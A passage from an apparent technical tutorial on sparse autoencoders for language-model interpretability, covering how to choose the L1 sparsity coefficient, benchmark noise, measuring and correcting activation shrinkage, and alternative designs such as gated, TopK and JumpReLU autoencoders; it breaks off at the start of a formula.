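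Chanin's audit found a more serious fault in the two tests that remove concepts by zeroing latents. On synthetic data, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. With ten latents zeroed, targeted probe perturbation scores did not correlate with how well the latents' directions matched the true features. With 500 zeroed, scores on both tests fell during training. Chanin recommends using neither test, so their results at different L0 values are a poor basis for choosing a coefficient.

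These gaps cover only the noise in scoring one autoencoder, and training adds more. Chanin trained four similar variants of one design from three random seeds each, and on several tests a different variant scored best with each seed. Rankings from different tests agreed moderately when the autoencoders were very different (an average rank correlation of 0.44) and hardly at all when they were similar (0.08). A benchmark can probably distinguish an autoencoder with an L0 of 20 from one with an L0 of 300, but probably not one with an L0 of 60 from one with an L0 of 80.

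The most reliable test in the audit was sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. With a single latent, the smallest reliable difference between scores is 0.004. The datasets come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on latents from Gemma Scope autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the *k* latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. Averaged over all datasets and values of *k*, autoencoders with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, while width made almost no difference.

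SAEBench found that moderate L0 values were sometimes best for probing. Its disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues is probably due in part to *k*, the number of latents each probe uses. SAEBench focuses on one latent, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used up to several hundred. A probe that uses many latents from an accurate code can recover most of the information in the activation vector, whether or not any single latent is meaningful. Testing with *k* = 1 is therefore better for choosing a λ that gives readable latents. A large *k* also makes the test too easy. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder in Chanin's synthetic experiments scored above 0.99 on single features, although the match between the learned directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

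Anyone who only needs a classifier is better off training it on the raw activations than tuning λ. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose between classifiers trained on latents and ordinary ones trained on raw activations. They chose the latent classifiers on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these as an option slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

### Missed cases and false alarms

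When a latent is used to detect a feature, its recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and its precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. A larger λ tends to lower recall and raise precision.

This follows from the threshold of λ/2. Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with another feature, which appears with a strength of 5. That feature then has a component of 0.75 along the latent's direction. If the encoder simply thresholds this component, the latent fires wrongly at λ = 1, where the threshold is 0.5, but stays off at λ = 2, where the threshold is 1. The larger coefficient also makes the latent miss its own feature when that feature has a strength of 0.8.

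Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the trade-off in SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. The data have 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average, and the autoencoders have 4,096 latents. They trained five designs, including L1, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five seeds each. Recall rose with L0 and precision fell. They summarised the two with the F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

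$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

The best autoencoder of any design reached about 0.88, while logistic regressions trained on the true labels averaged 0.974. No choice of L0 brought an autoencoder up to that level, even though the data was made to suit sparse autoencoders. In Chanin's later experiments on the same data, the F1 score for most designs peaked at a particular L0 and then fell, while the match between learned and true directions stayed high. A run can therefore learn good directions even if its latents fire at the wrong times.

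The right balance depends on how the latents will be used. These experiments didn't test monitoring, steering or circuit analysis, so the following recommendations are inferences from the trade-off.

For monitoring, a latent trained with a smaller λ may be the better starting point even if its F1 score is much lower. Suppose a concept appears on 100 of a million tokens. With a small λ, its latent fires on 90 of them and on 1,000 other tokens, for an F1 score of 0.15. With a larger λ, it fires on 70 of them and on 10 others, for an F1 score of 0.78. False positives are often weak activations, which the user can remove by raising the cutoff. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, the Arabic-script latent was precise at high activations but right only 25% of the time when it was barely active. No cutoff can recover the 30 cases that the second latent misses, because its activation there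 is exactly zero.

This is a reason to choose a fairly small λ and a separate cutoff for each latent, as long as the penalty is still strong enough to give good directions. A cutoff can't recover the cases a latent misses because of absorption, and covering those may take several latents. For instance, the Arabic-script latent did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent did.

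The cutoff also needs testing on the kind of text the monitor will process. One latent in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues perfectly separated English sentences containing "living room" from those without it. When the sentences were translated into another language, the latent ranked a sentence with the phrase above one without it only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Steering by adding a fixed amount of a latent's direction to every activation vector uses only the direction, so the latent's false firings don't matter. But if λ is so large that the direction contains other concepts, steering will push on those too. Removing a concept by zeroing its latent also depends on when the latent fires. At a recall of 70%, the concept remains in the other 30% of its appearances, and every false firing edits an unrelated token.

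**Circuit analysis.** Researchers trace how latents at one layer affect latents at later layers and the model's output. If 50 latents are active on a token at each of two layers, there are 2,500 possible connections between them, and with 200 there are 40,000. This favours a larger λ, which leaves fewer latents active, but whatever the latents miss ends up in the reconstruction error. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a method for finding circuits automatically, includes the error at each site as part of the circuit. Anthropic points out that, by this method, an autoencoder with no latents would give a very sparse circuit made entirely of errors. A sensible choice is the largest λ at which the errors carry only a small part of the effect under study.

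### A procedure for choosing

1. **Drop the faulty runs.** These include runs with mostly dead latents and runs that show clear signs of a penalty that is too weak or too strong, for instance in the decoder-similarity test of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

2. **Score the rest on the intended use.** For monitoring, that means precision and recall on labelled examples, with a logistic regression on the raw activations for comparison. Use one set of examples to choose the coefficient and another to report the result, because the best of five noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Short trial runs are good enough for a first comparison: in SAEBench, many scores had reached most of their final level after 50 million of 500 million training tokens. Probing is also cheap. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, it took about 3 minutes per autoencoder with 16,000 latents, after 15 minutes of preparation.

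3. **Repeat the scoring with new random seeds.** Treat coefficients as tied if the difference between them is no larger than the spread between repeats.

4. **Read random latents by hand.** Take perhaps 50 live latents from each remaining run and shuffle them together, so that the reader doesn't know which coefficient produced which latent. Look at weak activations as well as the strongest. With 50 latents per run, a result of 80% interpretable against 70% is well within chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points. Reading can expose a bad run, but it can't rank two similar ones.

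5. **Retrain the best two coefficients with a second seed.** Compare overall scores and not particular latents, many of which won't reappear. Chanin cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that two training runs of the same autoencoder shared only about 30% of their latents, although the most important latents of L1 autoencoders seem to be much more stable. If the second seed reverses the order, the two coefficients are tied for this purpose. The larger one then leaves fewer active latents to read on each token, while the smaller one keeps weak activations that a cutoff can remove later.

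## Measuring and correcting shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly as well as too rarely. For a single latent whose direction has length one, the strength that minimizes the loss is *f* = *a* − λ/2, where *a* is the component of the activation vector along that direction. At λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from strong and weak features alike, so a component of 10 gives a strength of 9.5 (5% lower) and a component of 1 gives 0.5 (50% lower). At λ = 2, the strengths fall to 9 and zero.

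Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with drawing attention to this problem in 2024. Wright and Sharkey trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a small language model, using a coefficient of 0.002 and an error averaged over 512 dimensions. This is equivalent to a coefficient of 1.024 with a summed error. According to the formula, every strength should fall by about 0.51, and features weaker than 0.51 should disappear.

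### What changes in a trained autoencoder

A trained encoder need not subtract exactly λ/2. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the encoder as one step of an iterative sparse-coding algorithm, with freely learned weights and offsets that partly make up for stopping after one step. Training could adjust these weights and offsets to raise the strengths again, but that would also raise the L1 penalty. The loss of strength differs between latents for several reasons.

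If two active latents have directions with cosine similarity ρ, solving for both strengths together shows that each shrinks by λ/(2(1 + ρ)). At λ = 1, each shrinks by 0.5 if the directions are at right angles, 0.33 if ρ = 0.5, and 1 if ρ = −0.5. Latents with similar directions shrink less because each one partly makes up for the other's shrinkage.

The simple formula for shrinkage doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs, but the decoder's offset makes shrinkage larger for more common features. The offset can supply part of a common feature on every input without adding to the penalty, so the latent supplies less. If a feature has constant strength and is present on a share *p* of inputs, the latent's activation shrinks by λ/(2(1 − *p*)). With λ = 1, that is 0.505 for a feature on 1% of inputs and 1 for a feature on half of them.

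Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a toy case in which a feature's component averages 2 when the feature is present. When it is absent, interference from other features produces a component with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 blocks 84% of the interference, but a ReLU also subtracts the threshold, so a component of 2 gives a strength of 1. Doubling the encoder's weights and offset restores the average, but a component of 1.5 now gives 1 and a component of 2.5 gives 3, so the latent underestimates weak appearances of the feature and overestimates strong ones. The researchers offer this example as an aid to intuition and didn't test it on a real model.

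Overlapping features can also lose strength even without a penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation vector (0.5, 0.2), because the opposed features mostly cancel. The encoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which was the strongest, appears weaker than the first.

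The decoder still copies (0.5, 0.2) perfectly. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation vector as strengths of 0.2 and 0, so no test based on reconstruction can detect this loss. Cui and colleagues prove that the loss disappears when features are so rare that almost no input contains two of them.

### The frozen-support test

The most direct test for shrinkage keeps the latents that the encoder chose and asks whether other strengths would copy the input better.

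1. Run the encoder on held-out activation vectors and record the support *S* of each one, meaning the set of latents that are active on it.
2. Freeze the support and the decoder.
3. For each activation vector, find the non-negative strengths *u* that minimise the reconstruction error, with no penalty:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \ge 0}\; \Big\|\, x - b_d - \sum_{i \in S} u_i\, d_i \,\Big\|_2^2 .$$

4. Compare the average strength and the reconstruction error before and after.

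If the penalty has been holding strengths down, they rise on average. The toy autoencoder with four latents gives these results for the input (3, 1):

| λ | Active strengths | Error | Strengths after refitting | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

At λ = 1, refitting removes all the error. At λ = 2, half of the error remains because the second latent is off and the refit can't use it. The test therefore measures only how much the latents that stay active have shrunk, and doesn't count latents that have been lost entirely.

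Each input has a single lowest refit error, but an approximate solver that starts from the encoder's strengths and stops early will underestimate the change. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses SciPy's non-negative least-squares solver in double precision to avoid this. The paper runs each problem twice, requires the two answers to be identical, and rejects any solution that fails numerical checks of optimality.

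Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues introduced the test for sparse autoencoders in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trace the refit itself to earlier methods, including k-SVD, a 2006 method for learning sparse codes, and the relaxed lasso of 2007. Refitting raised strengths on average in their ReLU autoencoders, which were trained with an L1 penalty. It changed strengths less in their TopK autoencoders, and in no consistent direction. Refitting noticeably improved reconstruction and the language model's predictions for both types.

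Mohamed Abdessalem Bal repeated the test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, on the toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The comparison used 5,000 held-out activation vectors and two autoencoders of similar sparsity:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Average change in active strengths | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK, *k* = 4 | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

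The change in strength is the evidence of shrinkage. A large drop in error after refitting is not enough to diagnose it, because a one-pass encoder sets some strengths too high and others too low even without an L1 penalty. The TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, and its error still fell by nearly two thirds. Some of the 91.2% must come from the same kind of error. It helps to run the test on a TopK autoencoder with the same L0 for comparison.

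Bal's result is about as large as the formula predicts. With λ = 0.1, each active latent should shrink by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the squared error if the directions are at right angles. The autoencoders trained with this coefficient had an average L0 of 4.42, so shrinkage would account for about 0.011 of their average error of 0.014. This check is rough because the directions can't all be at right angles in eight dimensions.

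Refitted strengths aren't necessarily the true ones either. Suppose an activation vector contains the direction (1, 0) with strength 3 and the direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 1, giving (3.6, 0.8). If only the latent for the first direction is active, refitting sets its strength to 3.6 instead of 3, because the second direction adds 0.6 along the first. Part of an increase after refitting can therefore compensate for latents that should have fired.

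### Measuring bias in the whole copy

A measure that takes less compute ignores individual latents and divides the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation. Wright and Sharkey used this ratio on six layers of Pythia-70m and found averages between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

This ratio exaggerates shrinkage, because an imperfect reconstruction should be shorter than the original activation vector. If the reconstruction points 30 degrees away from the original, its error is smallest when it has 87% of the original's length. Even without shrinkage, an autoencoder whose squared error is 20% of the inputs' squared length has a typical length ratio of about 0.89.

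Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore ask what single factor would make the copies most accurate. Their relative reconstruction bias is

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\big\|_2^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]} ,$$

where the averages run over the data. A value of 1 means no overall bias, and a value below 1 means that the copies are too small. The best correction is to divide every copy by γ.

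The next table gives γ for the L1 autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. The last column is for gated autoencoders, which apply the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that determines which latents are active.

| Site | λ on common scale | L0 | γ with L1 | Best increase in the copies | γ with gating at the nearest L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 20.4 | 10.4 | 0.773 | 29% | 1.003 |
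| | 15.3 | 16.0 | 0.810 | 23% | 0.997 |
| | 6.8 | 46.4 | 0.874 | 14% | 1.016 |
| MLP output | 8.5 | 26.0 | 0.865 | 16% | 1.004 |
| | 5.1 | 56.8 | 0.894 | 12% | 1.001 |
| Attention | 23.6 | 10.8 | 0.715 | 40% | 0.997 |
| | 7.9 | 50.3 | 0.841 | 19% | 0.994 |

Shrinkage gets worse as the coefficient rises, and reconstructions are still 11 to 16% too small at an L0 of about 50. Autoencoders with the same L0 can have different amounts of shrinkage, so no single correction factor will work for all of them. For example, three L1 autoencoders for the larger Pythia-2.8B all had an L0 of about 16, but γ was 0.966 for the residual stream at layer 4, 0.883 for the MLP at layer 12 and 0.780 for attention at layer 12.

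γ can be close to 1 even when the latents are biased. The two Gemma attention autoencoders with an L0 of 0.0 had γ values of 1.007 and 1.009. Their latents fired so rarely that the reconstructions were almost entirely the decoder's offset, which the penalty doesn't shrink. If the activation vectors have a large average, the offset can hide shrinkage in the same way. Subtracting the offset from both *x* and *x̂* before computing γ avoids this.

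Values of γ well above 1 are a sign of a problem other than shrinkage. One residual-stream run at layer 20 had γ = 2.179, so its reconstructions were more than twice as large as they should have been, and only 9.5% of its latents were alive. It still recovered 96% of the loss, so someone looking only at loss recovered and L0 could have missed the problem.

### Rescaling and fine-tuning

Dividing every copy by γ is the simplest correction, but it scales strong and weak latents by the same factor. For the toy input (3, 1) at λ = 1, the copy is (2.5, 0.5) and γ is 0.8125, so the corrected copy is (3.08, 0.62). This reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.15, but the weaker latent is still 38% too low and the stronger one is now slightly too high.

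Wright and Sharkey gave each latent its own scaling factor, placed between the encoder and the decoder. They then fine-tuned selected parts of the autoencoder without the L1 penalty and froze everything else. Each autoencoder had 2,048 latents, and L0 ranged from 13 to 81 across the six layers. The table shows the average improvement, where the perplexity gap is the worsening of the language model's predictions caused by using copies in place of the original activations:

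| What they trained | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| The original autoencoder, with the penalty (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scaling factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scaling factors and decoder offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scaling factors, decoder directions and decoder offset | 8.8% | 24.1% |

All three fine-tuned versions leave L0 unchanged because the frozen encoder still determines which latents fire. Training the encoder's biases, alone or with its weights, activated many more latents because no penalty limited them, so those versions were discarded. Training the decoder's directions changed them only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between old and new. Fine-tuning used the same 100 million tokens as before, but most versions converged within 20 to 30 million.

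The fitted scales at layer 5 also agree with the formula's prediction. If every latent loses the same amount, weak latents need the largest scaling factors, while the absolute increase should be unrelated to strength. The logarithm of a latent's strength had a correlation of −0.71 with its scaling factor and −0.08 with the absolute increase.

The formula did not predict how scaling factors vary with firing frequency. Wright and Sharkey had expected no correlation, but latents that fired more often received larger scaling factors, with a correlation of 0.79. The decoder's offset works in the same direction, but its effect is tiny for a latent that fires on 1 or 2% of tokens. The two researchers suspected that rare latents respond partly to interference from other features. Such noise makes the encoder's estimates too low, an effect known as regression dilution, and scaling the decoder can't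 remove the noise.

The 6 to 9% reduction in error is far smaller than Bal's 91.2%. Refitting computes new strengths for each input, so it also corrects the encoder's random errors, whereas a scaling factor is the same for all inputs. The data were also very different. A few latents can reconstruct an eight-dimensional toy vector almost perfectly, while much of the error on a language model comes from features for which no latent is active.

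A scaling factor also can't undo a constant subtraction. Suppose a feature appears equally often with strengths of 1 and 10, and its latent activates at 0.5 and 9.5 respectively. The best single factor is 1.055, which gives 0.53 and 10.02, so the weak appearances remain almost 50% too low. Adding 0.5 whenever the latent is active corrects both.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a correction for shrinkage by freezing a trained L1 autoencoder and learning a scale and a shift for each latent, applied only when the original encoder had activated that latent. On a one-layer GELU model, this removed the shrinkage bias from the corrected autoencoders. Someone with an existing L1 autoencoder can fit the same scale and shift by minimising the reconstruction error on fresh activations. The encoder still runs only once, and the correction doesn't change which latents are active or their directions.

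Another kind of fine-tuning targets the language model's predictions directly. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, replaces the reconstruction term for the last 25 million training tokens with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}} ,$$

where KL measures how much the language model's output probabilities change when the copy replaces the original. Recomputing α for every batch keeps the whole term equal in size to the original error, so the sparsity coefficient doesn't need retuning. The procedure reduced the increase in prediction loss by 20 to 50% on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

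This is useful for circuit analysis, where smaller errors mean that the latents account for more of the model's behaviour. However, it isn't a clean correction for shrinkage, because the L1 penalty stays in the loss and TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty, also improved significantly. For ReLU autoencoders, Karvonen found better scores on single-latent probing and RAVEL but worse scores on spurious correlation removal, a test that Chanin's later audit gives little reason to trust.

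### Solving for the strengths again

The refit in the frozen-support test can also correct shrinkage. For each input, the encoder selects the active latents, and a solver then sets their strengths. The relaxed lasso uses the same idea in regression. An ordinary lasso selects the variables, and a second fit with a smaller penalty, or none, estimates their coefficients.

Refitting gives the most accurate copy possible with the chosen latents, but it requires solving a least-squares problem for each token, with 50 unknowns if 50 latents are active. It also makes a latent's strength depend on which others are active, as in the example where a missing latent raised another from 3 to 3.6. If two active latents have almost the same direction, a small change in the input can move most of the strength from one to the other. Keeping a small penalty in the second fit makes this less likely but leaves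 some shrinkage.

Refitting is therefore better for checking a result than for replacing the encoder everywhere. A fitted scale and shift are easier to use when a latent's strength should depend only on its own input, such as in a monitor.

Refitting after training can't change what the decoder has already learned from shrunken strengths. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) moves the correction into training. Its method finds a sparse code with an iterative L1 search, refits the active strengths without the penalty, and uses the refitted strengths to update the decoder, so the decoder learns from the latents' full contributions. The method doesn't use a one-pass encoder during training, so it can't repair an ordinary sparse autoencoder that is already trained.

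A more powerful search can choose the active latents again as well as their strengths. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders of trained autoencoders with gradient pursuit, which adds latents one at a time and adjusts the strengths as it goes. This let them set any L0 without retraining. For a target of 30 active latents, the best decoder trained with an L1 penalty came from an autoencoder trained at an L0 of about 100. Even for a target of 10, decoders trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than those trained at about 10.

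This suggests that a strong penalty damages the directions as well as the strengths, so it may be better to train with a smaller λ and make the code sparser afterwards. Gao's team reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler method. They trained with a weak L1 penalty, then kept only the strongest latents or those above a fixed cutoff. This was sometimes more efficient than reaching the same L0 with a stronger penalty.

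When latents are at right angles, training with λ = 2 turns off every component below 1 and subtracts 1 from the rest. Training with λ = 0.5 and then dropping all strengths below 0.75 removes the same components but subtracts only 0.25 from the others. The penalty still has to be strong enough during training for the autoencoder to learn good directions, and it was too weak in the runs of Bal's sweep with the lowest penalties.

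### When shrinkage changes the conclusion

Shrinkage matters little if a single latent is used only to rank inputs, because subtracting a constant doesn't change their order. A cutoff chosen on labelled examples also already accounts for the bias. But reusing that cutoff on an autoencoder trained with a different λ can cause problems, since a cutoff of 5 corresponds to a component of 5.5 at λ = 1 and 7.5 at λ = 5.

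Comparisons between latents are less reliable. Components of 10 and 1 have a ratio of 10, but at λ = 1 their strengths have a ratio of 19, so the weaker feature looks about half as important as it should. In a trained autoencoder, the amount of shrinkage also varies between latents, so even their order can be wrong. Bal warns that this affects any analysis that ranks features by strength or uses strength to flag anomalies.

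Ablation underestimates the effect of weak features. Researchers often remove a latent by subtracting its contribution from the activation vector and leaving the reconstruction error in place. At λ = 1, this removes 95% of a feature with a strength of 10 but only half of a feature with a strength of 1. The weaker feature may seem unimportant because half of it remains in the activation vector.

Shrinkage doesn't affect steering that adds a fixed amount of a latent's direction. But it does matter if the amount is set to twice the latent's highest observed strength. At λ = 5, a feature that truly reaches 10 has an observed maximum of 7.5, so the amount added is 15 instead of 20. Two autoencoders with different coefficients would therefore steer by different amounts under the same rule. Anyone comparing their effects should first put the amounts on a common scale, for example by refitting the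 strengths.

Shrinkage is most misleading when it goes all the way to zero, as can happen in crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, in which each latent has one shared activation and a separate decoder vector for each model. Researchers use crosscoders to find what fine-tuning adds to a chat model. If a latent's decoder vector for the base model is close to zero, the latent seems to be specific to the chat model, but the L1 penalty may have shrunk that vector even though the base model represents the latent too.

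An L1 penalty can by itself create latents that appear specific to one model. When the penalty weights each strength by the lengths of both decoder directions, the threshold of λ/2 applies to each model separately. At λ = 5, a feature with a constant strength of 10 in the chat model and 2 in the base model then gets contributions of 7.5 and 0. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this "Complete Shrinkage". The paper examined an independently trained L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents, 265 of which appeared specific to the chat model. Its measurements suggest that many of the 265 were products of shrinkage, although some behaved differently in the two models.

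Shrinkage doesn't explain everything that goes wrong when an autoencoder's reconstructions replace a model's activations. Gurnee (2024) found that reconstruction errors harmed a language model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, and that shrinkage was not the cause. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that later studies found no such difference when they used another kind of random change for comparison. Neither result suggests that correcting shrinkage alone would restore the model's predictions.

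### What better strengths can't repair

Rescaling, shifting and refitting can't recover features that fell below the threshold, because all three keep the encoder's choice of active latents. Scaling an activation of zero, for example, leaves it at zero. A new search over the decoder's directions can recover some of these features, but only those that were given a direction during training.

Directions that mix several features also stay mixed. If a latent's direction is 60% one feature and 40% another, raising its strength adds more of both. Wright and Sharkey's version with a trainable decoder starts from latents already learned under the penalty. It can adjust their directions, but in practice it hardly changed them.

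Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how much correcting shrinkage helps by comparing three kinds of autoencoder on the one-layer GELU model. An L1 autoencoder corrected with a learned scale and shift for each latent was a little better than the original at the same L0. A gated autoencoder trained from the start was much better than both. Since the correction had removed the shrinkage, most of the gated design's advantage had to come from better encoder and decoder directions. Gao and colleagues likewise found that refitting closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK autoencoders.

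## When to use something other than an L1 penalty

An L1 coefficient sets both the threshold at which a latent fires and the amount subtracted from its activation. Newer designs separate these two effects during training, and some replace the coefficient with a setting that is easier to choose.

### Gated autoencoders

A gated autoencoder keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the decision whether a latent fires. In the design by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the encoder computes two numbers for each latent:

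$$g = W_g(x - b_d) + b_g, \qquad m = W_m(x - b_d) + b_m .$$

If the gate $g_i$ is positive, the latent's strength is $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)$. Otherwise it is zero. Each row of $W_m$ is the matching row of $W_g$ times a learned positive factor, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i) + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}}\|_2^2 .$$

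Here $\hat{x}_{\text{gate}}$ is the reconstruction the decoder would produce if it used the positive gate values as the strengths. The third term is needed because an on-off decision has no useful gradient, so the first term can't train the gate. The third term doesn't update the decoder.

The last two terms together are an ordinary L1 loss for the gate. If the latents' directions are at right angles, these terms are smallest when the gate value is *a* − λ/2, where *a* is the latent's component, and the gate opens at the usual threshold of λ/2. The strength can still equal *a*. At λ = 1, a component of 3 has a gate value of 2.5 and a strength of 3, while a component of 0.4 leaves the gate closed. The coefficient therefore means roughly the same as in an L1 autoencoder, and the same conversions and sweep apply.

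Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the computation in each training step. When Rajamanoharan's team let the third term also update the decoder, the results got worse, which is direct evidence that an L1 penalty harms the decoder's directions.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty. Its encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 .$$

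With a TopK activation, L0 is *k* on every input, so there is no coefficient to sweep or convert between conventions. The design does need protection against dead latents, because without it Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss that trains the strongest dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both measures, 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent autoencoder.

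You can set *k* directly, but choosing its value is as hard as choosing a target L0. The same team fitted a formula for the normalised error of autoencoders trained on GPT-4. For 131,072 latents, it gives errors of about 0.42, 0.37 and 0.34 at *k* = 32, 64 and 128. Each doubling of *k* lowers the error by about a tenth, and there is no minimum that would show which value to use.

TopK also uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs. BatchTopK lets this number vary by keeping the *Bk* largest values across a batch of *B* inputs. Suppose *k* = 2 and a batch has two inputs, with latent values of (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (2, 0.3, 0.1, 0). TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first input and 2 and 0.3 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), this flexibility improved reconstruction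 at the same average sparsity.

After training, an input's code shouldn't depend on the other inputs in its batch, so the autoencoder switches to a single cutoff for all latents, estimated from the training data (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In the example, any cutoff between 0.3 and 2 gives the same codes. A fixed cutoff doesn't guarantee *k*, so L0 can drift on text that differs from the training data, as it can with an L1 autoencoder.

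### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged and all others become zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such autoencoders with a penalty on the number of active latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \|z\|_0 .$$

With a penalty of λ times the number of active latents, the best threshold for a latent at right angles to the others is √λ. An L1 coefficient of 5 and a count coefficient of 6.25 both put the threshold at 2.5. Matching thresholds this way gives a rough first guess for one coefficient from the other, although the two autoencoders will learn different directions and may have different L0s.

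Training the threshold takes a trick. Raising θ slightly changes the code only on inputs where the latent's value was just above it. In any one batch there are usually no values close enough to matter, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over all data, however, changes smoothly with θ. Writing $\pi_i$ for the latent's value before the threshold and $p_i$ for the probability density of that value, the derivative is

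$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i) .$$

The first term in the brackets is the reconstruction lost by switching off borderline inputs, and λ is the penalty saved. Training estimates the difference from inputs whose value lies within ε/2 of the threshold. If the window ε is too narrow, few inputs fall into it and the estimate is noisy. If it is too wide, the estimate includes inputs that aren't borderline. The other weights get no gradient from the penalty, so they are trained only for reconstruction and activation strengths don't shrink.

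Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that ε = 0.001 worked well across models and layers for data scaled to a mean squared length of 1, but ε is still another setting to check. After tuning, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 1.0 for both ε and the initial threshold on their synthetic data.

There are three ways to reach a chosen L0. One is a sweep over λ, and another is the kind of controller that adjusts λ during training. The third replaces the penalty with one that is lowest at a target L\*:

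$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L^*} - 1\right)^2 .$$

With this version λ only sets how firmly training holds L0 near the target, much as *k* does in TopK.

### Penalties that flatten out

It is also possible to keep a penalty on the strengths but make its slope fall as they grow. Strong latents then shrink less. Three common choices are

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\,z_i), \qquad \lambda \sum_i \sqrt{z_i}, \qquad \lambda \sum_i z_i^{\,p} \ \text{ with } p \text{ falling from 1 during training.}$$

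The tanh penalty is nearly a count. With *c* = 4, a strength of 0.5 costs 0.96λ and a strength of 5 costs λ. The next table compares the designs with every threshold set to 1, again for directions at right angles:

| Penalty | λ for a threshold of 1 | Strength at *a* = 0.9 | At *a* = 1.5 | At *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 9 |
| L1 on the gate only | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Square root | 1.09 | 0 | 1.26 | 9.91 |
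| Tanh, *c* = 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.50 | 10 |
| Count, with JumpReLU | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 10 |

Flat penalties can leave a latent on even when switching it off would lower the loss, which the table doesn't show. For a component of 3 under a tanh penalty with λ = 20, leaving the latent on at a strength of 3 adds about 20 to the loss, while switching it off adds only 9. But the penalty's slope at 3 is practically zero, so gradient descent barely changes the strength. An L1 penalty has the same slope at every positive strength, so it can't get stuck this way when the directions are fixed. Annealing tries to get the benefits of both by starting with L1 and flattening the penalty later.

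When the data are multiplied by *s*, the coefficient of a flat penalty has to change by a different factor from L1's. A coefficient for $z^p$ has to be multiplied by $s^{2-p}$, which is *s* for L1 and $s^{1.5}$ for the square root. For tanh, λ has to be multiplied by *s*² and *c* divided by *s*. Annealing *p* downward with a fixed λ would penalise strong latents less and less as training went on, because a strength of 10 contributes 10 to the sum at *p* = 1 but 1.6 at *p* = 0.2.

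Anthropic's January 2025 recipe combines a tanh penalty with JumpReLU. Its main loss is

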